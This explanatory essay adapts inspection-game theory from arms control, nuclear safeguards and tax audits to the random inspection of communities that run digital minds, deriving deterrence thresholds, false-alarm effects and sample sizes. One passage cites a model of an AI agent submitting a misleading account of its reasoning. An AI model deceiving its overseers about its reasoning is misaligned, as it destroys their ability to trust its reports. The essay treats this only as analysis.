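# Random inspections to deter hidden mistreatment of digital minds

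## The problem: mistreatment that nobody outside can see

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and may have experiences that go well or badly for it. Candidates include future AI systems and simulations of human or animal brains, but whether any existing program qualifies is disputed. If some programs can suffer, whoever controls the hardware controls everything that happens to them, and can do so in private. Random inspection is one way to limit that power without watching every computation. An outside authority checks a small, unpredictable share of what people run and punishes heavily when it finds abuse. Arms-control analysts, nuclear inspectors and tax offices have used the same idea for decades, and mathematicians have developed a good deal of theory about it. Nobody seems to have published a version for digital minds, so applying the theory to them means borrowing results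 from work on problems such as hidden bomb tests and undeclared income.

Estimates of how soon the problem might arise, and how bad it would be, are guesses, though some are informed. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters early that year for *Futures with Digital Minds*. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that digital minds would exist by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. Many expected fast growth after that. On the median estimates, digital minds together could have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of the first one.

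Respondents also rated how those minds would fare, ten years after the first of them, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). The median answer was 5 and the mean 4.4, while 20% of those who answered expected more bad than good. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who already think digital minds plausible or important. Even taken at face value, this mild optimism is about total welfare, which can be positive while a great many minds live in misery.

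### Many communities, one minimum

The setting is a world of self-governing communities, each running digital minds in its own way. The philosopher Robert Nozick sketched the politics of such a world in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his "framework for utopia", people found whatever sort of community they like, others join or leave, and a minimal common authority keeps the peace. The blogger Scott Alexander described a similar world in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), where any sufficiently large group of like-minded friends gets a ship and an island. A central body called UniGov stops the islands from invading one another, deals with spillovers such as carbon emissions, and guarantees that anyone can leave for free.

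Alexander saw that the ticket out does too little for children. An abused child may not know that leaving is possible, or may believe that leaving would betray the family. His UniGov therefore enforces strict laws on child-rearing and sends every child a teacher, who describes the other communities and explains where to ask for a way out.

Digital minds are in a worse position than those children. UniGov can send a teacher because it knows the child exists. A community can start a digital mind that nobody outside has heard of, control everything it perceives, and give it no embassy to walk to. A right of exit is worth very little to such a mind, so its protection has to come from a rule that binds the people who run it. That rule is the welfare floor, the minimum treatment that every community has agreed to give the minds it runs. Each community can do as it likes above that minimum. An authority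 called the keeper enforces the floor across communities and sends the inspectors.

*Three kinds of digital minds governance*, an essay on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, distinguishes preventive, protective and integrative governance. Preventive governance would stop people from creating digital minds. Protective governance would guard the basic interests of existing ones, for instance against pointless suffering or arbitrary destruction. Integrative governance would bring them into society, with rights to own property, make contracts or vote. A welfare floor is only protective, so communities that disagree about whether to create digital minds, or whether to let them vote, could still all sign it.

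### Why abuse could happen out of sight

Much of the mistreatment might come from economic incentives. Respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey said that developers may optimise a system for usefulness and obedience without considering whether it is happy, that training may involve harsh punishment signals, and that many digital minds may spend their existence on monotonous work. Other respondents replied that a contented mind may be more productive and easier to sell. Both can be true of different kinds of work. Where good treatment is profitable, a community has no reason to go below the floor, and the keeper has little to do. Inspections matter where decent conditions use extra computing time or slow the work down, and the community would rather not provide them.

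Deliberate cruelty is presumably rarer, but the worst cases would be very bad, since a person who designs a mind may be able to make it suffer more intensely than any animal can. *Project Ideas* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, counts user demand for AI that people can abuse as an obstacle to treating AI systems well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general worry "mind crime" in *Superintelligence* (2014), thinking chiefly of an AI that harms conscious beings it simulates inside its own processes.

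Mistreatment of a digital mind is easy to hide. An operator can copy a mind, mistreat one copy and show visitors the other. It can pause the mind before inspectors arrive and resume afterwards, or erase it and leave no body. The operator can also run the mind fast. At a thousand times human speed, an eight-hour night would hold about eleven months of life, if experience does speed up with processing, which is unsettled. The victim may have no way to complain, and may have learned in training to say that it feels nothing. Caviola and Saad's respondents expected only a minority of digital minds to deny their experiences systematically, but in a huge population that minority would still include many minds.

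In a passage that Forethought quotes, Bostrom and his co-author Carl Shulman suggest that operators of the most advanced AI systems permanently store each system's state when they shut it down, so that somebody could later revive it and give it a better existence. This would perhaps cost around 0.1% of the budget for running the system. Stored states would also help with the problem of erasure, because an inspector could examine them after the event. Bostrom and Shulman also want the largest AI organisations to appoint an "algorithmic welfare officer" to represent digital minds. The officer would be useful against neglect, but less useful against mistreatment that is the organisation's policy, because the organisation pays the officer's salary.

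Forethought lists how to enforce a ban from the outside among the questions that still need technical proposals. The obvious method, monitoring all computation, would expose everybody's private affairs, nearly all of which have nothing to do with digital minds, and would give whoever operated the system an alarming amount of power. But setting a minimum standard without inspections could leave the minds in an unscrupulous community even more hidden from help than before. *Three kinds of digital minds governance* warns that penalties give developers a reason to hide the features that mark a system as a digital mind, or to move the work to another jurisdiction. Random inspection is a middle option, and the question is how little of it would be enough.

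### Inspection games

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector with too few resources to check everything and an inspectee who has promised to obey a rule but would gain by breaking it unseen. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, illustrates the logic with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that the ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. But fines are a poor measure of success. A single inspector for the whole network would collect plenty of fines because many passengers would ride free, while checking every passenger would bring in none because everybody would buy a ticket.

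Neither extreme lasts. If everyone pays, the operator can save money by cutting the checks, and passengers then stop paying. The model has a single equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own), in which both sides act at random. The operator checks just often enough that riding free costs as much, on average, as a ticket.

The game theory of inspection grew out of the attempt to ban nuclear tests. In the early 1960s the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of inspection. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, modelled an inspector with a fixed number of inspections to use within a set period or over a series of events. Under a test ban the events were tremors, each of which might be an earthquake or a secret explosion. *A price leadership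 method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) added that the inspector can announce a random strategy in advance, while the inspectee, having already promised to comply, can hardly announce that it means to cheat. This asymmetry is the basis of inspector leadership, in which the inspector announces and commits to a random inspection rate before the inspectee chooses what to do.

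*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes how inspection models developed after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Inspectors under the treaty audited stocks of nuclear material, and the models had to include statistics because even an honest measurement can be wrong. After about 1985, more demanding treaties covered missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons, and the non-proliferation system was perceived to have failed in Iraq and North Korea. Analysts then began to study where the technical and political sides of verification meet.

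By then the model was also being used outside arms control. *On the Inspection Game* (Ferguson and Melolidakis) recasts it as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys applications including auditing, accounting and environmental surveillance, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) also lists tax audits and fare evasion.

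For digital minds the inspectee is a community and the inspector works for the keeper. The quantities are these:

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| q | inspection rate | the probability that inspectors check a given community, mind or period |
| g | gain | what the community gets from a violation that nobody catches |
| f | penalty | what a caught community loses on top of the forfeited gain, in the same units as g |
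| λ | detection rate | the probability that an inspection of a violator finds the violation |
| α | false-alarm rate | the probability that an inspection of a compliant community reports a violation |
| q* | deterrence threshold | the lowest inspection rate at which violating no longer pays |
| D | goal quantity | the number of mistreated minds that a sampling plan aims to detect |

Notation varies between authors; Avenhaus, for example, writes b for the penalty and d for the gain in his arms-control model. The error rates λ and α are easy to confuse. Inspections miss more violators when λ is low. A high α means that more innocent communities are punished, and it also weakens deterrence, because a community that risks punishment even if it complies has less to lose by cheating.

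### Deterrence and assurance

Inspections can provide deterrence by making a community expect to lose more than it gains from a violation, so that a community that weighs its chances will comply. They can also provide assurance, which means that inspectors would almost surely find a violation if one occurred. The amount of inspection that achieves one of these purposes may be far too little for the other.

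Inspections can deter cheating even when they are unlikely to catch it quickly, as an invented example shows. Suppose a community saves $1 million a month by running its digital minds below the minimum standard of treatment. If caught, it would lose that month's saving and pay a further $20 million. Inspectors check it in any given month with a probability of 10%, and they always recognise a violation when they look. A month of cheating then has a 90% chance of gaining the community $1 million and a 10% chance of losing it $20 million, for an average loss of $1.1 million, so it does better to comply. If it cheats for a month anyway, it has a 90% chance of getting away with it. If it keeps cheating, and each month's draw is independent, the inspectors have a 72% chance of catching it within a year and need 29 months to pass 95%. To have a 95% chance of catching it within the first month, they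 would have to inspect nine and a half times as often.

Catching a violator is only half of deterrence. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements: Deterrence vs. Detection* (Ikle 1960), a RAND study, examines what happens after someone detects an evasion: how world opinion and the injured country react, which measures would restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and which would go beyond restoration. The distinction between restoring and going further also applies to the welfare floor. If a keeper only takes back what the community saved by violating the floor, f is zero and the community has nothing to lose by trying.

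Deterrence should come first here because of timing as well as cost. In arms control, inspectors may arrive before the worst harm is done. Von Stengel gives the example of a series of thefts of nuclear material in which the thief gains most by completing the bomb, so an inspector who interrupts the thefts can prevent its completion. A mistreated mind has already suffered by the time anyone finds out. Detection may rescue it and spare others, but it cannot undo the months of mistreatment.

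Other communities that take on the burden of meeting the minimum standard will still want some evidence that their neighbours meet it too. If inspections are rare, they have only an argument that cheating would be foolish. Evidence also matters when the penalty fails to deter an offender.

### What the theory takes for granted

The argument depends on three assumptions, the first being that inspectors can test whether the floor is met. *Some preconditions for effective digital minds governance*, from the same blog, explains why this is hard. Researchers would have to settle which observable features of a system are evidence of morally significant ones, and then establish which systems have those features. Whatever indicator they choose, companies then have a reason to game it. If the law protects systems with a certain architecture from arbitrary deletion, a company has a reason to remove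 that architecture while keeping the capabilities, and perhaps the suffering. In inspection-game terms, λ may start high and fall once communities learn what the inspectors look for.

Communities could avoid part of this difficulty by writing the minimum standard as a list of actions forbidden to operators, which records can reveal, rather than feelings forbidden in their digital minds. However, this standard will sometimes protect programs that feel nothing and miss harms that nobody thought to list.

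The second assumption is that a community weighs gains against losses. Avenhaus reports that arms-control officials often objected to this approach because it treats a state that has ratified a treaty as a potential cheat. He answers that nobody can show that compliance is the best choice without working out what would follow from a violation. The assumption seems reasonable for companies, which Caviola and Saad's respondents expected to produce most digital minds. It is weaker for a sadist acting alone, but the penalty still falls on his whole community, which gives his neighbours a motive to look into what he is running.

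The last assumption, that inspectors can reach whatever they select, may be the most fragile of the three. Dresher's memorandum already allowed for an inspectee who tampers with the population from which the inspector draws the sample. Computers make such tampering easy. If a community withholds a data centre from the list it gives the keeper, a random draw from that list cannot select it, and raising the penalty does not protect the minds inside.

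## Calculating the lowest inspection rate that deters

Suppose for now that a community has hidden none of its hardware and knows how often the inspectors come. Set its payoff from complying with the welfare floor at zero.

Inspectors have to turn up (probability q) and then find the violation (probability λ), so they catch a violator with probability λq. A violating community therefore keeps its gain g with probability 1 − λq, and with probability λq it forfeits g and pays the penalty f. On average it gets:

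(1 − λq)g − λqf = g − λq(g + f)

Complying is at least as good when this average is zero or less, which means that λq(g + f) is at least g. Dividing by λ(g + f) gives the deterrence threshold:

q* = g / (λ(g + f))

If inspectors never miss a violation, q* is 1/21, or 4.8%, for the community that saves $1 million a month and risks a $20 million penalty. A monthly rate of 10% is about twice the rate needed to deter violations.

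Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, give the same rate as half of a theorem about an inspector and a potential lawbreaker. In their simplest example, a violator gains 2 if the inspector stays away and loses 1 if he comes, so q* is two-thirds. Neither side in their game commits in advance, so the inspector inspects at exactly q* and some violations continue, as with the Munich ticket checks. A keeper that commits to a rate slightly above q* makes complying strictly better than violating, provided that communities believe the announcement.

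The threshold depends on how large the penalty is relative to the gain, and on how good the inspectors are:

| f/g | q* if inspectors find every violation they look at (λ = 1) | q* if they find half (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 9 | 10% | 20% |
| 99 | 1% | 2% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Some parts of a welfare floor would need few inspections to enforce. A community that didn't keep the stored states that Bostrom and Shulman suggest would save perhaps 0.1% of its running budget. If the penalty were 1% of that budget, inspectors who never missed a violation would need to check only 9.1% of the time to deter this.

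The penalty f includes everything a caught community loses beyond the gain, so it can be much larger than the fine. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2025) models a firm that has to leave the business if an auditor catches it. The threshold for a single period is the same as the one above, but if the firm also values what it would have earned later, a lower audit rate is enough to deter it. With g = 1, a fine of 9 and future business worth 10, counting the future business lowers q* from 10% to 5%.

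All the quantities have to refer to the same period. If inspectors come at most once a year and can then read the whole year's records, the gain at stake is a year's saving. For the community above, that saving is $12 million, so with a $20 million penalty, q* is 37.5% a year.

Work on AI published in 2026 derives the same inequality in other ways. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) study people whom an algorithm sorts, such as loan applicants, who can either earn a good score or fake one. Faking is no longer worthwhile when the probability of detection, times the difference in value between being accepted and being caught, is at least what the applicant saves by faking. The saving corresponds to g and the difference to g + f. In their example, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or misreport assets at a cost of 0.2, and being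 caught is 2 worse than being accepted. The saving is 0.4, so the probability of detection has to be at least 0.4/2, or 20%. The applicant misreports assets when the probability is 5% and earns the credential when it is 40%.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies the reasoning to two rival countries that agree to pause frontier AI development. Each country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds, and 1.0 from the race that follows if the other side finds out in time. A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught in time, so a detection probability of 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%, is enough to deter it. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration and says there is no evidence to guide some of them.

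Here too, assurance takes far more monitoring than deterrence. Cheating at this threshold would succeed 68% of the time, and cutting that to 5% would take nearly eight times as much monitoring. The threshold also rises as computing power grows. In Gan's example, the time available to respond to a secret advance falls from 12 months to 5.7 over the first two years of the pause, and the monitoring needed for deterrence roughly doubles. A keeper has a similar reason to recalculate q* when hardware improves, since faster computers let a community do more to its digital minds between visits.

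### When no rate is high enough

A keeper cannot inspect more than 100% of the time, so deterrence is impossible if the formula gives a q* above 1. For certain inspection to deter, λ(g + f) must be greater than g, which is the same as:

λf > (1 − λ)g

The left side is the average penalty for a violator who is certain to be inspected, and the right side is the gain that violator keeps on average. Kolokoltsov and colleagues assume this condition from the start, because otherwise an inspected violator would not have been better off complying. If inspections find half of the violations they check for, the penalty must be larger than the gain. If they find a tenth, it must be more than nine times the gain, and if they find one in a hundred, more than 99 times. The 100% entry in the table above is exactly on the boundary, where a community that is inspected every time is indifferent between complying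 and violating.

Up to that limit, visiting more often and looking more carefully are interchangeable, because only the product λq matters. In a worked example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a fault in a checked control 80% of the time. The chance of catching any given fault is therefore 32% in one audit and 69% over three yearly audits. By the threshold formula, a 32% chance deters if the penalty is more than about 2.1 times the gain. The example supports an argument for better detection over more auditors, since automated checks cost almost nothing to repeat.

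That argument is stronger for digital minds than for data controls. Inspectors know roughly what a faulty data control looks like, but a test for mistreatment of a digital mind may start out with a very low λ. More inspections can make up for a poor test only until the inspection rate reaches 100%.

### Inspections that accuse the innocent

The calculation so far assumes that a compliant community is never penalized. With a false-alarm rate of α, complying costs αqf on average. Earlier models often leave this out. Lukyanov assumes that a compliant firm never produces a finding, and Kolokoltsov and colleagues omit false alarms from their own game, though they list several earlier models that include them.

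The derivation needs one more term. The community complies if its average loss from false alarms is no worse than its average result from violating:

−αqf ≥ g − λq(g + f)

Moving the terms in q to one side gives q(λg + λf − αf) ≥ g, and so:

q* = g / (λg + (λ − α)f)

If g = 1, f = 9, λ = 0.6 and α = 0.05, the denominator is 0.6 + 0.55 × 9 = 5.55, and q* is 18.0%. Without false alarms, q* would be 16.7%. The difference is small because these inspectors are twelve times as likely to accuse a violator as an innocent community. With the same g and f, but λ = 0.3 and α = 0.2, false alarms raise q* from 33% to 83%.

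The penalty now multiplies λ − α, the difference between a guilty community's chance of being accused and an innocent one's. Deterrence is possible only if (λ − α)f is greater than (1 − λ)g. If inspectors accuse both equally often, no penalty is large enough, because complying does not make a community less likely to be penalized. If inspectors are more likely to accuse the innocent, a larger penalty makes violating more attractive. This could happen if violators train their digital minds to appear content and honest communities do not.

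The keeper has some control over these errors. If it demands less evidence before reporting a violation, both λ and α go up. Avenhaus and colleagues' survey of inspection games treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing, where this trade-off is familiar. Suppose that a looser standard of evidence raises λ from 0.6 to 0.8 and α from 0.05 to 0.2. With g = 1 and f = 9, q* falls from 18.0% to 16.1%, but an innocent community faces a false accusation in 3.2% of periods instead of 0.9%. If the penalty for those accusations is severe, a lower q* is a poor reason to choose the looser standard.

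Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also allow for false alarms, but in their model these do not change the threshold. An applicant who cannot honestly qualify can avoid the auditors by not applying, so false alarms do not make honesty less attractive to him. A community could similarly avoid inspections by running no digital minds. If it keeps running them, it faces inspections however it treats them, so the formula with α is the right one.

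### Choosing a rate without knowing the gain or the test's power

The keeper will have to guess at g. It can estimate how much extra computing time decent conditions require, because compliant communities use that time openly, but it can hardly measure what a cruel owner gets out of cruelty. Estimating λ is at least as hard, since nobody can count the violations that inspectors missed.

A cautious keeper sets q for the largest gain and the weakest detection rate that it considers plausible. How much this costs depends on how wide the ranges are. With f = 9 and α = 0.05, the thresholds are:

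| | g = 0.5 | g = 1 | g = 2 | g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.9 | 6% | 12% | 21% | 36% |
| λ = 0.6 | 10% | 18% | 33% | 54% |
| λ = 0.3 | 21% | 39% | 70% | impossible |

Doubling the gain g slightly less than doubles the threshold q*, because a community with more to gain also has more to forfeit. Halving the detection rate λ doubles q* if there are no false alarms and more than doubles it if there are. Starting from g = 1 and λ = 0.6, doubling g raises q* from 18% to 33%, and halving λ raises it to 39%. If a keeper's central guess is g = 1 and λ = 0.6, but it thinks g could be as high as 2 and λ as low as 0.3, it has to inspect 70% of the time, almost four times as often as the central guess requires. At g = 4 and λ = 0.3 the formula gives 116%, which is impossible, so the keeper would need a better test or a larger penalty.

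It still makes sense to err on the high side. At a rate slightly above the threshold, the keeper pays for some unnecessary visits and makes a few more false accusations, whereas at a rate slightly below it, a community that calculates carefully will violate every time. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, too, the share of applicants whom the firm classifies correctly jumps at the detection rate just high enough to stop faking. It then declines slowly, because extra audits can only harm honest applicants, which is a reason to keep the margin modest. If communities differ, a single rate for all of them has to be high enough to deter the one that loses least when caught.

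*Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) shows how to build in such a margin. In its model, an auditor checks reports from a sender who could gain by lying, and sets the audit rate so that a lie loses a fixed amount δ on average instead of breaking even. If the true gain exceeds the estimate by less than δ, lying still loses on average. If inspectors catch every violation and raise no false alarms, the rate is (g + δ)/(g + f). With g = 1, f = 9 and δ = 0.5, it is 15% instead of 10%, and it deters any community whose true gain is below about 1.59. The guarantee holds only if the auditor can collect the penalties and the sender believes the auditor will keep to the audit rate.

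Sometimes the keeper can avoid guessing how much a violator gains by tying the penalty to the gain. In *Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026), a firm caught by the US tax authority pays a fixed multiple π of the tax it evaded, and an audit probability of 1/π deters evasion of any size. If a caught community had to pay ten times what it had saved, inspectors who never missed mistreatment would need to come 10% of the time, regardless of the size of the saving. This works for savings that show up in accounts, such as computing time, because inspectors can measure them after catching somebody, but it does not work for sadism, where the gain is a pleasure they cannot measure.

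The cost of concealment reduces the gain from cheating. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) models an AI agent that can submit a misleading account of its reasoning, and includes the cost of producing that account. The printed inequality implies that this cost makes misreporting harder to deter, but the payoffs in the same model imply the opposite. If a cheating community must spend k on decoy minds and false records, whether or not inspectors catch it, the threshold without false alarms becomes (g − k)/(λ(g + f)). With g = 1, f = 9, λ = 1 and k = 0.3, q* falls from 10% to 7%. Requirements that make it expensive to keep a second set of records can therefore replace some inspections. The keeper should be cautious about relying on this, because a deception built in software is often easy to repeat.

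One reason to assume a low λ is that a community that means to cheat will prefer whatever violation the inspectors are worst at finding. An average detection rate over all the ways of mistreating a digital mind would therefore be too optimistic. Avenhaus and colleagues account for this in their solution, as Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe it. The inspector sets an acceptable rate of false alarms, then picks the test that does best against the violation hardest for that test to find.

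A community can also comply with the floor only in part. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models an AI operator with a legal duty to remove people's data from a trained model. The operator chooses how thoroughly to remove it, and an auditor runs statistical tests that detect sloppy removal more easily than near-complete removal. The operator removes the data more thoroughly as audits become more intensive, with no single threshold, but each further increase in auditing achieves less than the one before.

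Small violations of a welfare floor can therefore be harder to deter than large ones. Suppose that a community gains 1 from severe mistreatment, which inspectors find 90% of the time, and 0.3 from mild mistreatment, which they find 20% of the time. With f = 9 and α = 0.05, deterring the severe kind requires an inspection rate of 12%, and deterring the mild kind requires 21%. A keeper that could inspect at a rate of only 12% would end the severe mistreatment and leave some of the mild kind, which may be acceptable.

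If we are unsure whether any test detects suffering in a machine, we are also unsure about λ. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a test works and lets inspectors find 60% of violations. Otherwise, it reacts to something irrelevant and flags violators and non-violators alike 5% of the time. The average detection rate is then 32.5%. With g = 1 and f = 9, q* rises to 36%, from 18% for a test known to work.

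That average is valid only if the community is as unsure about the test as the keeper is. If the community has found out that the test is useless, λ equals α from its point of view, and no inspection rate will deter it. A keeper should therefore worry most about communities with better researchers than its own. A useless test can still deter communities for as long as they believe in it.

Running several tests helps less when they make the same errors. Three independent tests that each find half of all violations will together find 87.5%. Lin and colleagues assume this kind of independence, but they warn that tests on the same model may make correlated errors. If all three tests depend on the same theory of what suffering looks like in a program, and that theory is wrong, running three is no better than running one. Tests based on rival theories would be more useful, but if one alarm is enough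 to convict, each added test also raises the chance of a false conviction. Three independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would wrongly convict a compliant community 14% of the time.

Writing the floor as a list of forbidden acts removes this source of doubt about λ. The keeper can then measure λ directly by having a test system break the rules and counting how often inspectors notice.

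### Communities that gamble or misjudge the odds

The formulas assume that a community cares only about its average result. A risk-averse community dislikes a small chance of a large loss more than the average suggests, so a lower inspection rate deters it. A risk-seeking one finds the gamble attractive and needs a higher rate. To calculate the thresholds, replace each payoff x by a utility u(x), which measures how much the community values it. Without false alarms, the threshold becomes:

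q* = (u(g) − u(0)) / (λ(u(g) − u(−f)))

For an idea of the size of the effect, take a community that would pay 1.2 to avoid tossing a fair coin for a stake of 5, and another that would pay 1.2 for the chance to toss it. (The utilities are exponential, u(x) = 1 − e^(−0.1x) for the first and u(x) = e^(0.1x) − 1 for the second.) With g = 1, λ = 0.6 and α = 0.05 as before, and false alarms included, the thresholds are:

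| Attitude to risk | q* with f = 9 | q* with f = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 11% | under 0.001% |
| Neutral | 18% | 1.8% |
| Risk-seeking | 27% | 17% |

Attitude to risk matters about as much as a moderate error in g under the smaller penalty, but it determines whether the scheme works under the larger one. A keeper that raised the penalty to 99 and cut inspections to 2% would deter the risk-neutral community but have no effect on the gambler, who is deterred only if the inspection rate is at least 17%. Raising the penalty further would hardly help, because very large losses all feel about equally bad to this gambler.

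Real communities may behave like the gambler without enjoying risk. A community close to bankruptcy cannot lose more than it has, and a leader who expects to be gone before the inspectors come may ignore the penalty. If the keeper does not know which communities are like this, moderate penalties with fairly frequent inspections are safer than enormous penalties with very rare inspections.

A community also has to know the inspection rate, since it responds to what it believes the rate to be. If q* is 10% and the keeper inspects 15% of the time, a community that thinks the rate is 5% will still violate. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti make the same point about audits that a firm keeps secret. If people believe the rate is lower than it is, the firm pays for audits that deter nobody.

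This mistake is easy to make when inspections are rare, because few people see one. At 1% a month, 89% of communities go a year without an inspection. Kolokoltsov and colleagues study people who copy whoever seems to be doing better instead of calculating. If these people compare the average results of many violators and many compliant people, q* is unchanged. But at that rate, a community that watched ten violators for a month would have a 90% chance of seeing all ten go unpunished.

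A lack of audits can also mislead firms that reason well. In Lukyanov's model, the firm does not know whether the inspector is working normally or lacks the capacity to carry out many audits. Each period without an audit makes the firm think limited capacity is more likely. After enough such periods, the firm breaks the rules, even if the inspector is working normally and trying as hard as possible.

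Suppose that a working keeper inspects 20% of the time and a broken one 2%, that a community starts out 80% sure that its keeper works, and that q* is 10%. At first the community expects an inspection rate of 16.4% and complies. After eight periods without an inspection it expects 9.9% and, if it considers only the current period, starts to cheat. A working keeper will, by chance, go eight periods in a row without inspecting a community about 17% of the time.

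## Choosing how many minds to check

So far we have considered only whether inspectors visit a community. But inspectors who visit a community with a billion digital minds can examine only a few of them, and they may miss the mistreated ones. Their chance of catching a violator depends on how many minds they check and how many the community mistreats. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with warehouses full of containers. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and its statistics manual, IAEA (1982), has a simple formula for the number of containers to test. The same formula applies to digital minds with little change.

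### What the inspectors draw

Inspectors need a list to draw from, but a list of minds is hard to keep accurate. Operators can copy, pause and delete minds in seconds, so the list may be out of date before anyone uses it. People may disagree about whether two copies that share most of their memories are one mind or two. The community would also have to write the list itself, and it would leave out any program that it did not consider a mind, or claimed not to.

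If inspectors pick from a list of minds, a mind that runs for an hour is as likely to be picked as one that runs for a year. They can avoid this by listing hours of each mind's experience instead. A mind that runs a thousand times as fast as the others then has a thousand times as many entries and is proportionally more likely to be picked. Inspectors would examine the record of the chosen hour, so the method works only if communities keep records. A billion minds running at normal speed would produce a list of 8.8 trillion hours a year, but the length of the list matters very little.

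Machines are easier to count than minds. A machine has a serial number, takes up space, uses electricity, and exists whether or not anybody thinks it is running a mind. But a community can choose which minds share a machine, so it can group the mistreated ones together. Suppose a million machines run a thousand minds each, and a million of those billion minds are mistreated. If the community spread the mistreated minds evenly, every machine would run one, and a thorough search of any machine would find it. If the community put them all on the same thousand machines, inspectors who drew a machine at random would pick one of those only 0.1% of the time. That is no better than drawing minds at random, so searching all thousand minds on each machine would waste effort. It takes less work to draw a machine at random, list the minds it is running at that moment, and check one of them at random.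 If all machines run the same number of minds, every mind has the same chance of being checked, and nobody has to list the minds in advance.

Whichever list the inspectors use, it has to be complete, because a random draw cannot reach machines that are missing from it.

### The chance of finding at least one

Suppose the list is complete. The community runs N minds and mistreats D of them. Inspectors draw n minds at random, never the same one twice, and recognise mistreatment whenever they see it. The first mind they draw is a well-treated one with probability (N − D)/N. If it is, then N − 1 minds remain, of which N − D − 1 are well treated, and so on. The chance that the whole sample misses is:

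(N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − D − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

If two of ten minds are mistreated and inspectors check three at random, the chance that they miss both is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or 46.7%. They find at least one mistreated mind 53.3% of the time.

The long product is awkward to solve for n, but there is a good shortcut. Each mistreated mind has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, and so a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of it. If these chances were independent, all D would stay out with probability (1 − n/N)^D. They are not quite independent, because each mind left out leaves more room in the sample for the others, so the shortcut slightly overstates the chance of missing. In the small example it gives 49%. Let β be the chance of missing every mistreated mind that the keeper is willing to accept. Setting (1 − n/N)^D equal to β and solving for n gives:

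n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

The IAEA manual uses this formula, rounding the answer up. In one of its examples, a plant stores 12,000 containers, each holding 20 kg of uranium, and inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting the loss if 1,500 kg is missing. A thief would have to empty 75 containers to take that much, and the formula gives a sample of 470. The formula slightly overestimates the number of checks needed. Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the exact calculation saves at most three checks in any case relevant to nuclear safeguards.

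Nobody seems to have published such numbers for digital minds. The figures here and in the rest of the discussion of sample sizes are new arithmetic, not findings from the literature. For a community with one billion minds and inspectors who recognise all mistreatment, the formula gives:

| Mistreated minds (D) | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks for a 10% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
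| 1 | 950 million | 100 million |
| 100 | 29.5 million | 1.05 million |
| 10,000 | 300,000 | 10,500 |
| 1 million | 2,996 | 106 |

A 10% chance of detection is enough to deter a community if the penalty is at least nine times the gain. If a community mistreats a million of its billion minds, inspectors can reach that chance by checking 106 at random. A 95% chance takes about 3,000 checks, and certainty would take 999,000,001, one more than the number of well-treated minds.

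The required sample depends almost entirely on the share of minds that the community mistreats. If it mistreats D of its N minds, and D is more than a handful, inspectors need about 3N/D checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. If it mistreats one mind in a thousand, about 3,000 checks are enough, whether the community has a billion minds or a trillion. Sampling from a list of trillions of hours likewise takes no more checks than sampling from a list of minds, if the share with mistreatment is the same. But if the community mistreats only 100 minds out of a billion, inspectors need 29.5 million checks for a 95% chance of detection, and over a million for even a 10% chance.

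### What should count as a significant amount of mistreatment

Before using the formula, somebody has to choose D. Nuclear inspectors plan around a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material needed to make one bomb (8 kg for plutonium). The IAEA manual takes a target amount like this as given and divides it by the contents of one container, because a thief trying to escape notice will empty as few containers as possible. The result is the goal quantity D, the number of emptied containers that the sample is meant to detect. In practice, some containers hold more than others. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017) examines this case when the thief still empties as few containers as possible. The number of emptied containers then varies at random, and so does the sample size needed to detect them.

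A community that wants to save a certain amount has a similar reason to treat as few minds as possible very badly. The goal quantity would then be the total saving that worries the keeper, divided by the most the community can gain from one mind. A container cannot lose more than it holds, but nobody knows of a comparable limit on this gain. If one mind can do the work of a thousand by running a thousand times as fast, a goal quantity that counts minds is far too lenient, and the keeper should count hours of experience instead.

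A more serious weakness of the analogy is that suffering has no threshold below which it stops mattering. Half a significant quantity of plutonium is not enough for a bomb, but mistreating half a million minds is presumably about half as bad as mistreating a million. Choosing D therefore partly means choosing how much abuse to risk overlooking. If the keeper has a limited budget, it has to make that choice to get assurance, but it can sometimes avoid it if it only wants deterrence.

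### Letting the community choose how many to mistreat

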